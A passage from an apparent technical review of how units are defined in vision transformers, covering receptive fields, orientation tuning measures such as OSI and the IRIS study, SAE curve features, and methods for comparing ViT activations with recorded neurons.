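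When the cell's weighted sum is below zero, every derivative is zero, so the map for that image is blank. A gradient therefore describes the effect of small changes to one image. A spot of light on a dark screen is a much larger change and can produce a different result.

### What rotation leaves unchanged

Let $g_p$ be the row of 768 derivatives of a token's channels with respect to pixel $p$:

$$g_p=\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial I_p},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial z_{768}}{\partial I_p}\right)$$

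If we rotate the residual stream, the token's vector $z$ becomes $zR$ and its derivatives become $g_pR$. The sum of their squares is

$$(g_pR)(g_pR)^{\top}=g_p\,RR^{\top}g_p^{\top}=g_p\,g_p^{\top}=\sum_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial I_p}\right)^2$$

which is the same as before. This holds for every pixel and every image, so it also holds for the average over images. The map of these sums is an aggregate receptive field for the token at that layer, and its size doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

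The receptive field of a single channel does depend on it. Suppose there are two channels, and pixel A affects only channel 1, with a derivative of 1, while pixel B affects both channels, with a derivative of 0.71 for each.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivatives of channels 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Derivatives after a 45-degree rotation | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Sum of squares, before and after | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
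| Sum of absolute values, before and after | 1, 1.41 | 1.41, 1 |

Before the rotation, channel 1 responds to both pixels, A and B, and channel 2 responds only to B. Afterwards, channel 1 responds only to A. For each pixel, the sum of squares across the channels is 1 both before and after the rotation. The sum of absolute values makes B look more influential before the rotation and A more influential afterwards, so it is not a safe substitute.

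With hundreds of channels, the difference is usually smaller. If a pixel's derivatives are spread over the channels like draws from a Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their root mean square, whichever axes are used. The ratio departs from 0.8 when a few channels carry most of the effect.

The aggregate also gives a baseline for single units, because it has the same shape as the average squared field of random directions. For a random direction of length 1, the expected squared derivative is $g_pg_p^{\top}/768$. Clearly smaller fields for channels than for random directions would be evidence that the channel axes are special for location. If the fields are the same size, saying that "channel 300 has a receptive field 40 pixels wide" describes the layer more than the channel.

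### The field of each candidate

| Response | What its receptive field looks like | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel at one patch | Usually strongest at its own patch; changes if the axes rotate | Kept, except at high-norm tokens |
| One channel averaged over patches | The combined fields of 196 entries, covering the whole image | Lost |
| One channel at the class token | Empty before the first block, then potentially the whole image | None of its own |
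| One MLP neuron at one patch | The field of its input direction, scaled by the slope of GELU | Kept |
| One SAE feature at one patch | The field of a learned direction; blank when the feature is inactive | Kept |
| One head's attention map | Not a derivative, but a set of weights over tokens | Kept only as far as each token still describes its own patch |

Before the first block, a channel at one patch depends on 16 by 16 pixels. Averaging the channel over all patches turns its receptive field into the same small filter repeated 196 times, each copy at 1/196 of the strength. The measured size of this field would be the entire image, although nothing in the averaged channel combines information from different patches.

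For an MLP neuron, the chain rule multiplies the field of the pre-activation by the slope of GELU. The slope is 1.09 at a pre-activation of 2 and −0.012 at −3, so an image that produces −3 scales the field down about 90 times more than an image that produces 2. Images that leave the neuron inactive therefore add almost nothing to its average field, and inactive features in a TopK SAE add exactly nothing to theirs. Mapping the field of the pre-activation as well can separate what a neuron or feature could respond to from how often it is active.

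Attention maps look the most like receptive fields, but they also need the most caution to interpret. By a late layer, a token contains information gathered from other patches, and a head that attends to the token receives that information. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens appear as bright spots in attention maps. A bright spot over a patch of sky may therefore mean that the head is collecting global information stored there, not that the sky matters.

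### Fields that change with the image

A convolution applies fixed weights, but a head's weights depend on the image. If $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ is the head's output at token $i$, its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial I_p}=\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial I_p}+\sum_j \frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial I_p}\,v_j$$

A pixel can affect an attention head's output by changing the content that the head moves or where the head attends. Both effects vary from image to image, so the receptive field of a unit that reads this output can move, whereas a simple cell's receptive field stays in one part of the visual field.

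Averaging a unit's receptive field over images hides how the field moves between them. Suppose a unit in a ViT with 224-pixel images responds only to the patch containing a dog's nose. On each image, its field has a spread (the root-mean-square distance from its centre) of about 6.5 pixels. If noses are equally common everywhere, the average map is uniform and has a spread of about 91 pixels. Averaging the spreads from each image instead gives about 6.5 pixels. If a study reports only the size of the average map, readers can't tell whether the field is small and moves or is large and stays still.

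### Early measurements of attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced a simpler measure in the original ViT paper. A head's attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$d_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert \text{position}_i-\text{position}_j\rVert$$

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" likened a head's average attention distance to receptive field size. Some heads attended to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stayed local, and the distance increased with depth. For comparison, a head that attended equally to all patches of a 224-by-224-pixel image would have an average distance of nearly 120 pixels.

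In 2021, Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a very large private collection of labelled photographs, the lowest layers again had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global heads. Two large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn local attention in their early layers, and they also classified images much less accurately. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn it from ImageNet alone.

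A head's attention distance doesn't describe the shape of the region it attends to. *Teaching Matters* (2022) aligned and combined attention maps and found several kinds of local head. Some attended almost entirely to the query token's own position, some to a wider neighbourhood, some along a row or column, and some to a position off to one side. Every model examined had heads of the last kind. An off-centre head could have the same attention distance as one that attends evenly to the token's surroundings, but only the off-centre head can distinguish a feature on the left from one on the right.

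Raghu and colleagues also measured gradient fields for the central token, averaging absolute gradients over all channels and 32 images. Lower layers had larger fields in ViTs than in ResNets, and the ViT fields became much more global around the middle of the network. The ViT fields still depended strongly on the central patch because the residual stream carries each patch's original content forward.

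Most of this central peak disappeared when they measured the output of later attention layers before it was added to the residual stream. So even within one layer and at one token, how local a ViT appears depends on where the analyst reads the value.

### Does training make the fields larger or smaller?

*Are ViTs as global as we think?* (Huang, Kotar and colleagues, 2024) compared the receptive fields of trained and untrained ViTs with those of convolutional networks, measuring each attention layer's output both before and after its addition to the residual stream. Before the addition, the output in untrained ViTs depended about equally on nearly the whole image, and training made these fields much smaller. After the addition, the fields were concentrated on the corresponding patch with or without training. In trained ViTs, they grew with depth roughly as in convolutional networks.

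In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used the gradient method to test whether a ViT that learned only from retinal waves would develop organisation similar to that of a newborn animal's visual system. These waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth, and the visual system already has some of its adult organisation when the animal is born.

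Researchers trained small ViTs, with four to six layers, on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves. The training rewarded the networks for giving similar outputs to images within a 300-millisecond window and different outputs to images further apart in time. After training, early layers distinguished lines by orientation, and later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour. To measure receptive fields, the researchers showed the networks 29 views of a rotating object and computed how far the gradient map spread from its centre.

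In untrained networks, receptive fields hardly grew from layer to layer. They did grow after training, and more training images produced more growth. When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the training images, the networks looked much like untrained ones. Shuffling is a good control because it keeps the same images and removes only their order, so this result supports the claim that temporal continuity matters for this training method.

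Huang and colleagues found that training shrinks receptive fields, but only in the attention output. Pandey and colleagues measured whole layers and how their fields changed with depth, so both results can be true.

Pandey and colleagues averaged the activations over several central tokens and all channels, then took the gradient of that average. Because they averaged over channels first, they measured the receptive field of a single direction, the all-ones direction, rather than the aggregate field of the layer. If their networks use standard layer normalisation, this is also the only direction in the residual stream that no later layer uses as input. Its field may well resemble those of other directions, but that needs checking. Summing the squared derivatives instead would have avoided this problem.

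Their measure of size is also sensitive to faint, distant influences, because it weights each pixel by its squared distance from the centre. If a field covered the central 24 by 24 pixels of their 64-pixel images evenly, spreading 10% of its weight evenly over the whole image would increase the measured size by about 60%. The reported growth could therefore come partly from a weak background rather than a broader central field, although the gradient maps they show do look broader in later layers. Because the experiment uses a single test object and one direction per layer, it is better evidence of a difference between the training conditions than of a close match to the receptive fields of a newborn animal's neurons.

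### V1T and the fields of recorded neurons

In *V1T*, Li, Cornacchia and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT to predict the activity of real neurons. Their main data came from five mice looking at photographs, with more than 7,000 V1 neurons recorded in each mouse. The ViT cut each image into overlapping patches, one for nearly every pixel, which gave it 1,653 positions. For each recorded neuron, a separate readout learned one position and a set of weights for the channels there. Each neuron therefore corresponds to a direction in the channels at one position. Because the readout begins with a weighted sum, rotating the ViT's final channels and adjusting the weights to match would leave every prediction the same.

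Li and colleagues state that the ViT's attention correlates with the population receptive field, the region of the image that drives the recorded cells as a group. They combined the attention weights across all heads and layers into one map per image. These maps were brightest near the centre, where the experimenters had placed the population receptive field by positioning the screen. The match is only visual, since they did not measure a correlation between the two maps, and a central peak could have other causes. They did correlate the centre of the attention map with the position of the mouse's pupil. This correlation averaged 0.53 horizontally and 0.41 vertically, so attention moved partly with the animal's gaze.

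Their more informative measurement used the predicted responses of individual neurons. They showed the trained model 500,000 images of random noise, multiplied each image by a neuron's predicted response, and added the results into a map. Pixels that tend to be bright when the response is high stand out in this map. They fitted an oval to each neuron's map and found an average spread of 3.0 pixels horizontally and 2.6 vertically, on an image 64 pixels wide. A convolutional model of the same neurons gave 5.1 and 3.1. A ViT can therefore learn narrow receptive fields when they fit the data, even though its architecture allows every position to influence every other.

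The noise method is closely related to the gradient. For Gaussian noise, the response-weighted average equals the average signed derivative, up to a constant, and the uniform noise that Li and colleagues used should behave similarly. The method needs only stimuli and responses, so an experimenter could apply it in the same way to a living cell and a ViT. But because the derivatives keep their signs, it can miss a unit that responds equally to a light bar and a dark bar in the same place. The two effects cancel and leave a blank map, as happened when Hubel and Wiesel tested a complex cell with spots of light.

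## How the choice of unit changes orientation tuning

Neuroscientists have measured orientation tuning in V1 for decades, so it is a natural first comparison with a ViT. The same ViT, shown the same stripes, can appear to have many orientation-selective units or none, depending on which axes the analyst treats as units and how the analyst computes a tuning curve from the activations.

### The orientation selectivity index

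Stripes have the same orientation after a turn of 180 degrees, so angles run from 0 to 180 and then repeat. The *orientation selectivity index* (OSI) treats each response as an arrow. The arrow's length is the response $r_k$, and it points at twice the stimulus angle $\theta_k$. Doubling the angle makes the arrows for 0 and 180 degrees point the same way, and those for 0 and 90 degrees point in opposite ways. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths:

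$$\mathrm{OSI}=\frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

A unit that responds at only one angle scores 1, and a unit that responds equally at every angle scores 0. *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores* applies the same formula to recorded neurons, and Mohan and colleagues use it for ViTs in IRIS.

An older index compares only the response at the preferred angle with the response 90 degrees away. It gives the same value to the curve (1, 0.9, 0, 0.9), measured at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and the much sharper curve (1, 0, 0, 0). The arrow formula gives 0.36 for the first and 1 for the second. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, concluded that the older index is poorly suited to quantitative work.

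The formula requires non-negative responses. Firing rates are never negative, but residual-stream channels often are. For the responses (1, 0, −1, 0), the arrows sum to a length of 2 but the responses sum to 0, so the index is undefined. An analyst has to make the curve non-negative first, for instance by subtracting its lowest value or squaring it.

### Rotating two tuned units

Suppose unit A responds to the four angles with (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and unit B with (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5). A's arrows at 45 and 135 degrees cancel, leaving a length of 1 out of a total response of 2, so its OSI is 0.5. B also has an OSI of 0.5 but prefers the perpendicular orientation. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees replaces A and B with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2.

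| Unit | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | OSI after subtracting the minimum | OSI after squaring and taking the root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | none (flat) | 0 |
| Difference | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If units with an orientation selectivity index (OSI) of at least 0.3 count as selective, the original axes have two selective units. The rotated axes have one if the analyst subtracts the minimum response, but none if the analyst squares the responses, because the difference unit then responds equally to 0 and 90 degrees.

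The information is the same throughout, since A and B can be computed from their sum and difference. Even the original count of two is somewhat misleading, because A and B add up to 1 at every angle, so B adds no information once A is known.

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) makes the same point about brains. A rotation preserves the distances between stimuli, so a few selective neurons or many weakly tuned ones can produce the same geometry.

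### What IRIS measures

Mohan and colleagues tested whether ViTs develop a V1-like orientation code, and where in the network. They used 720 images of stripes that faded out from the centre, covering 36 orientations (5 degrees apart), four phases (a quarter of a cycle apart) and five spatial frequencies (how fine the stripes were). In models with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, the finest stripes had about five or six cycles across the image. Each cycle was therefore wider than two patches, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models encode the orientation of finer detail.

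They recorded activity at nine depths in each network and defined three kinds of unit. "Raw coordinates" are token-by-channel entries of the residual stream, MLP neurons are values after GELU, and SAE features come from a separate dictionary for each block. In all three cases they averaged each response over the patches and left out the class token. They then combined the four phases $\phi$ into one response for each angle and frequency $f$:

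$$\bar r(\theta,f)=\sqrt{\tfrac14\sum_{\phi} r(\theta,\phi,f)^2}$$

Taking the root mean square of a unit's responses at four phases comes from the energy model of complex cells. If the response varies with phase as $a\cos(\phi+\delta)$, the four squared responses always average to $a^2/2$, so the combined response is $0.71a$ wherever the stripes fall. For each unit, the researchers then subtracted the minimum from each tuning curve and chose the frequency with the highest OSI.

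IRIS has three measures of single units and one of the whole population.

| Measure | What it describes | Does it change if the axes rotate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSI | How strongly one unit prefers one orientation | Yes |
| Orientation recruitment score (ORS) | The share of units with significant selectivity | Yes |
| Bandwidth | How sharply the selective units are tuned | Yes |
| Representational similarity score (RSS) | Whether similar orientations produce similar activation vectors | No |

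For the ORS, the researchers shuffled the orientation labels on a unit's five frequency curves many times, each time computing the OSI of each curve and keeping the highest. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an OSI at least as high as the real one. Keeping the highest of five in each shuffle is a good precaution, because the unit's real OSI is also the highest of five.

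For bandwidth, they fitted a bell-shaped curve to each selective unit:

$$r(\theta)=b+A\,e^{\kappa[\cos 2(\theta-\theta_{\text{pref}})-1]},\qquad \text{half-width}=\tfrac12\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

The half-width is the angle at which the fitted response has dropped halfway to the floor $b$. A $\kappa$ of 2 gives about 25 degrees. (IRIS assigns 90 degrees whenever $\kappa$ is below 0.69, on the grounds that the curve never drops that far. In fact the formula works down to 0.35, and a $\kappa$ of 0.5 gives 56 degrees. The paper describes such units as rare, so the averages should hardly change.)

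RSS uses the channels' averages over patches as one vector $\mathbf a_i$ for each stimulus. It is the correlation, over all pairs of stimuli, between two kinds of distance:

$$D^{\text{act}}_{ij}=1-\frac{\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf a_j}{\lVert\mathbf a_i\rVert\lVert\mathbf a_j\rVert},\qquad D^{\text{orient}}_{ij}=\frac{\text{angle between the stimuli}}{90^\circ}$$

For units A and B, RSS is 0.32 both before and after the rotation. The value is low because the pair gives identical responses to 45 and 135 degrees, which are as different as two orientations can be.

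### Differences between training methods and over training

Mohan and colleagues compared large ViTs trained in different ways. In most of them, RSS rose over the first layers and then fell. It stayed high until about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and DINOv3, but collapsed within the first 10% of AIMv2's layers, which learns by predicting a sequence piece by piece. In the masked autoencoder, it was still rising at the last layer.

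The counts of selective SAE features followed a similar pattern. Most selective features were in early layers. They disappeared earliest in AIMv2, and the masked autoencoder had the most in its deep layers. Typical half-widths were between 15 and 40 degrees, the range the researchers mark as V1-like. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but DINOv3's were more broadly tuned.

Model size mattered much less than training method. Within OpenCLIP, DINOv2, DeiT III (a supervised ViT) and the masked autoencoder, models of different sizes had nearly the same RSS curve when lined up by relative depth. AIMv2 was the exception, and it is the only family whose larger models have wider layers but no more blocks. The researchers therefore suggest that width changes what a layer encodes while depth does not, which is a reasonable guess but rests on one family.

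The researchers conclude that training method has a stronger effect than data or architecture. They compared three caption-trained models with different data, but the model families also differ from one another in training data. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training method from that of data.

They also followed one model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, through its training checkpoints, this time using MLP neurons. Training raised the share of selective neurons in early and middle layers above the level of an untrained network, and lowered it in deep layers. The earliest layers settled first. The figures show average OSI, ORS and average circular variance, but OSI is one minus the circular variance, so average circular variance adds no separate evidence.

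RSS was also useful for choosing which blocks to fine-tune. The researchers fine-tuned six ViTs on nine tasks, each time freezing the blocks before some starting depth. The best starting depth was at or near the RSS peak. RSS, which requires no choice of unit, predicted performance better than the other measures they tried, including OSI, ORS and bandwidth. There are two reasons for caution. Performance falls at late starting depths partly because fewer blocks can change, so any measure that declines with depth would correlate with it. The reported match between the RSS peak and the best starting depth is also hard to reconcile with the masked autoencoder, whose RSS was highest at the last layer even though fine-tuning only the last few blocks worked badly.

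### How the processing affects the count

IRIS has no figure or table that compares the three kinds of unit on one model. Its comparison of training methods uses SAE features, while its training history uses MLP neurons from a larger model. These results therefore can't show whether an SAE has more orientation-selective units than the MLP. Several processing steps would also complicate such a comparison.

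Averaging over patches before squaring can erase a channel's orientation tuning. IRIS defines a raw coordinate as one channel at one patch, but averaging reduces a channel's 196 entries in ViT-B/16 to one number. Suppose a channel works like a simple cell and responds with 1 at a patch where a bright stripe falls and −1 where a dark stripe falls. These responses average to 0, which is still 0 when squared. Squaring at each patch first would give an average of 1. In early layers, where channels are closest to linear filters, much of the tuning could vanish this way. An MLP neuron would lose less tuning, because GELU turns 1 and −1 into 0.84 and −0.16, which average to 0.34.

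Squaring also discards a channel's sign. A channel with responses (−1, −2, −3, −2) has its highest value at 0 degrees, but after squaring and taking the root, its curve is (1, 2, 3, 2), which peaks at 90 degrees. Losing the sign hardly affects MLP neurons, whose negative values are tiny, or the SAE features in IRIS, which are never negative. A difference between channels and features could therefore come from the squaring as well as from the axes.

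The choice of spatial frequency affects the measured tuning of every kind of unit. Suppose a unit responds to coarse stripes with (10, 5, 0, 5) and to fine stripes with (0, 0, 1, 0). IRIS would select the fine stripes, because their OSI is 1 rather than 0.5, and report that the unit is sharply tuned to 90 degrees. The study of carnivore V1 measured orientation tuning at each cell's preferred frequency. That rule would select the coarse stripes here and give a preference for 0 degrees. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which studies networks trained to predict activity in mouse V1, averages over phase and frequency instead. This also gives a preference for 0 degrees, with a tuning curve of (5, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5).

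Subtracting the minimum has the largest effect. A unit whose response is $10+0.001\cos 2\theta$ varies by only 0.02% as the stripes turn, and its OSI without subtraction is 0.00005. After subtraction the OSI is 0.5, however small the amplitude of the cosine term. The shuffling test doesn't exclude such a unit, because shuffling reorders the responses without changing their range. With 36 angles and five curves of this shape, only about one shuffle in 20 would reach an OSI of 0.26, so the unit would pass easily.

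In a recorded neuron, random variation between trials makes a very shallow tuning curve impossible to detect. A ViT's responses don't vary between trials, so the ORS counts any unit whose response varies smoothly with a single peak, however small the variation. Many random directions might also meet this criterion, which would help explain why even an untrained network has selective neurons. Reporting the size of the variation along with the ORS, and repeating the count on randomly rotated axes, would show how many units are selective in a stronger sense.

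The SAEs are small, with 2,048 features each, only twice the number of channels in a large ViT. The researchers trained each one on about 50,000 to 66,000 token vectors from 256 photographs in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They rotated each photograph by a random angle so that horizontal and vertical edges wouldn't dominate. An SAE trained on so few scenes may contain features that represent those scenes rather than the ViT's general content.

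They also used the same sparsity penalty for every model and block so that the counts would be comparable, but equal penalties don't guarantee equal sparsity. If activations are ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error grows a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so the features can be much less sparse. The description of the SAEs includes no step that puts activations on a common scale.

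In some blocks, fewer than 20 of the 2,048 features were selective, although about 100 should pass a 5% test by chance if their curves were random. Most features in those blocks probably did not respond to the stripes. If so, the ORS there reflects what the dictionary covers more than how the ViT treats orientation.

### Tuning and decoding

A layer can contain precise information about orientation without having many selective units. Mohan and colleagues tested for this with a linear decoder, which predicts orientation from a weighted sum of all the pooled channel values. They trained it to predict $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, because these have the same values at 0 and 180 degrees, and tested it on stripes left out of training. It explained more than 95% of the variance in every model and layer, including layers where RSS had already fallen.

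A toy layer with four channels shows how decoding and RSS can give different results. The first two channels are (10, 0) for coarse stripes and (0, 10) for fine ones, and the other two are $(\cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the orientation of the stripes. A decoder can read the orientation perfectly from the last two channels, but RSS across these stimuli is only about 0.01 because the difference between coarse and fine stripes accounts for nearly all of the distance between activation vectors.

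Another odd result is that the toy layer has no selective units under IRIS's measure of single units. The channel $\cos 2\theta$ peaks at 0 degrees and reaches its lowest point at 90. Squaring turns it into a curve with two equal peaks, so its OSI is 0. The same happens to $\sin 2\theta$.

A low OSI, ORS or RSS in a deep layer is therefore not evidence that a ViT has discarded orientation. But the decoding result is also limited, because the 720 images differ only in angle, phase and frequency, and the decoder trained on stripes with the same frequencies as the test stripes. Leaving a whole frequency out of training, or testing on edges in photographs, would be a harder test. An untrained ViT would be a useful baseline, since orientation is easy to recover from the pixels and even random weights might preserve it.

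Measures of a whole population can also miss differences in tuning. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a training term that pushed hidden neurons that preferred the same digit to respond similarly. These neurons became more sharply tuned to single digits, but accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The distances between stimuli in these networks correlated with those in ordinary networks at 0.961, about as strongly as the distances in ordinary networks correlated with each other (0.958).

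The networks with sharper tuning were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28.2% compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training term also changed the connections between neurons, so tuning may not be the cause. Still, the neurons in this experiment have fixed axes, so their tuning curves describe something about the network that its geometry doesn't determine.

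### Curve detectors

Unlike a stripe, a curve looks different after a turn of 180 degrees, so its orientation runs through the full 360. A unit that responds to curves as $1+\cos\theta$ responds most strongly at one angle, but its OSI is 0 because doubling the angles makes the responses cancel in the sum. The version of the index for direction of movement, which uses $e^{i\theta}$ in place of $e^{2i\theta}$, gives 0.5.

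The best-known curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. Researchers usually plot them as radial tuning curves, in which the distance from the centre shows the response to a curve at that angle. A sharply tuned unit appears as a single narrow lobe. The lobes of the original family of neurons had gaps between them, at orientations the neurons didn't cover well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found features that filled some of these gaps.

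Kim and colleagues found similar detectors in a ViT while labelling their SAE features by hand. Each curve detector in the second layer responded consistently to one angle, and together the detectors covered the whole circle. Their radial tuning curves are among the most like those of biological neurons for any unit in a ViT. The curves show that the residual stream contains directions with this kind of tuning, but they don't establish how many, because the number found could depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary.

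In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the separate petals in InceptionV1 are slices of a single object. They replaced the single directions of an SAE with blocks of several directions that switch on or off together. With 16-dimensional blocks, one block stayed active for curves at every angle and reconstructed the whole family. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves of different frequencies. The waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

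The twofold wave has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version. Fel and colleagues use this symmetry to explain an older observation that some curve neurons respond to both.

This block's activity can be summarized as a single number, the length of its activation vector, which indicates whether a curve is present. Since the block is active for all curves, plotting that length against orientation could give a nearly flat tuning curve, even though the vector's position in the block's 16 dimensions encodes the angle. An analyst could plot one of the 16 coordinates instead, but the axes can be rotated within the block without changing what it represents, so "coordinate 3 of the curve block" is as arbitrary a unit as "channel 300".

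Fel and colleagues call the many separate SAE curve features an artefact of the method. That is a fair reading for SAE features, since one block can replace many of them. It is less convincing for the original neurons, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each one and so passes on the separate slices. The researchers also chose the block's size, though they have evidence from a ViT that using more than one dimension is reasonable. In DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions still used only about three on average.

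### Other definitions of a unit in orientation studies

Bertram and colleagues are among the few ViT researchers who say exactly what they count as a neuron. They showed ViT-B/16 moving patterns, treated each token-by-channel entry as a neuron, and kept 2,000 of a layer's 151,296 entries by selecting for high activation. Defining neurons this way preserves each unit's location, but the selection favours entries with massive activations, so the sample could poorly represent how a typical entry responds. They make no claims about how the ViT's units are organised and present the analysis as a demonstration that their method can be applied to transformers.

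Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, uses the term "orientation selectivity" in a different sense, for how accurately a model decodes a line's angle. Bahador fine-tuned a ViT to report the angle of a line in synthetic images, and its median error fell from about 30 degrees for the shortest lines to around 2 degrees for the longest. The study plots no tuning curves for single units, but it does call three attention heads in one layer edge detectors, based on their attention maps.

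Bahador also found the smallest errors for horizontal lines, at 180 degrees, and compared this with the human advantage for horizontal and vertical lines. A simpler explanation is the training target, which mapped angles from 0 to 360 degrees onto a scale from −1 to 1, with 180 degrees in the middle. A network that is unsure and guesses near the middle will make its smallest errors there. A line at 0 degrees is also horizontal, so a real preference for horizontal lines should appear at both angles. Predicting $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, as IRIS does, would avoid the problem.

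The definition of a unit also affects comparisons with recorded cells. Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how closely a model resembles the primate visual system, includes one that compares the distribution of single-neuron properties in a model with the distribution in a brain area. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) explains that this benchmark uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose every recorded cell had an OSI of 0.5. The gap for units A and B would be 0, a perfect match. After the rotation, the gap would be 0.5 if the analyst subtracted the minimum and 1, the worst possible value, if the analyst squared the responses.

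## Comparing vision-transformer units with brain recordings

Comparing tuning indices relates a ViT to the brain only through summaries of their responses. A more direct method is to show the same images to the ViT and to an animal or a person, then test how well the ViT's activations account for the recorded brain responses. Some of these comparisons give the same result whichever axes the analyst treats as units, while in others the score depends largely on that choice.

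### Predicting a recorded neuron

An encoding model predicts a recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the vision transformer's activations. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per activation, and let $y$ be the neuron's responses to those images. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights $w$ that make $Xw$ as close as possible to $y$ on a set of training images. The analyst then tests the predictions on new images.

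Now mix the activations with any invertible matrix $M$, so that the table becomes $XM$. The weights $M^{-1}w$ give

$$(XM)(M^{-1}w)=Xw$$

so the mixed activations can produce exactly the same predictions as the originals, and least squares picks the same one. A layer's 768 channels therefore predict the neuron exactly as well as 768 rotated directions do. This assumes more images than activations. An analyst who uses all 151,296 token-by-channel entries has many weightings that fit the training images perfectly, and the usual choice among them, the smallest weights, stays the same only if $M$ is a rotation.

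Ridge regression, which most studies with many activations use, adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Rotating the activations rotates the ridge weights without changing their length, so the penalty and the predictions stay the same. Rescaling the activations does change the predictions. Suppose one activation equals the neuron's response on every training image, its squared values sum to 1, and $\lambda=1$. Ridge gives it a weight of 0.5 and predicts half the response. If we multiply the activation by 10, ridge predicts 99% of the response. Channels are routinely rescaled to the same variance before fitting, and this makes the predictions depend on the choice of channel axes.

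Without that step, a good prediction from "the channels of layer 8" is a result about layer 8 and says nothing about its channels.

### Choices that do affect the prediction

The choice of layer matters because attention and GELU come between one layer and the next, and a linear map generally cannot undo them. The position within a layer matters for the same reason. As with the linear classifiers of Odonnat and colleagues, MLP pre-activations add nothing to a linear prediction that already uses the MLP's input, but the values after GELU can improve it.

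Pooling over patches discards information about position, which can be needed to predict a neuron's response. Suppose a V1 neuron responds to a bar at patch 1 but not at patch 2, and a channel has the value 1 at the patch containing the bar and 0 elsewhere. The channel's average over patches is the same in both cases, so it can't predict whether the neuron responds, but the channel's value at patch 1 predicts this perfectly. V1T avoids this problem by learning a position for each recorded neuron.

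A linear encoding model also has no threshold, whereas a neuron's firing rate reflects one. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in simulated animals, copies of a convolutional network trained from different random seeds. Before each nonlinearity, the activations of two copies were close to linearly related. After it, linear regression from one copy to another worked only moderately well in the middle layers. The researchers compare activations before the nonlinearity to the voltages that inputs produce in a cell, and activations after it to firing rates.

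They then inverted one copy's nonlinearity, fitted a linear map and reapplied the nonlinearity. This predicted the other copy substantially better, and a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did only slightly better than that. A purely linear encoding model could therefore underestimate how well a ViT matches recorded spikes. Adding a threshold after the weighted sum would help, and the result still wouldn't depend on how the ViT's axes are rotated.

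### Matching one unit to one neuron

An analyst can instead look for the single unit that correlates best with each recorded neuron, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of axes. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out a simple case in which one system's unit follows a single feature and the other's is an equal mix of $k$ independent features, including that one. The two units correlate at $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. A regression could still predict the neuron perfectly if the other units let it separate the features.

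The argument for one-to-one matching is that it is strict, whereas regression is so flexible that quite different networks may predict the same neuron equally well. Thobani and colleagues tested this in their simulated animals by checking how well each method distinguished one layer from another. They used soft matching, which pairs single units but allows populations of different sizes. Soft matching predicted responses less well than linear regression. It also distinguished layers poorly, because even the same layer in two copies of a network matched badly.

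They recommend using the strictest kind of mapping that still translates accurately between animals, and applying it in both directions. A similar check is useful for ViTs, because two ViTs of the same design can fail to match channel by channel, as the class-token experiment by Kapoor and colleagues showed. A low one-to-one score between a ViT's channels and a brain area is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

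### Comparing whole populations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without pairing their units. For each system, the analyst computes the distance between the responses to every pair of images. The analyst then correlates the two lists of distances. IRIS's population measure is a version of RSA that uses differences in stimulus angle in place of the second system's distances.

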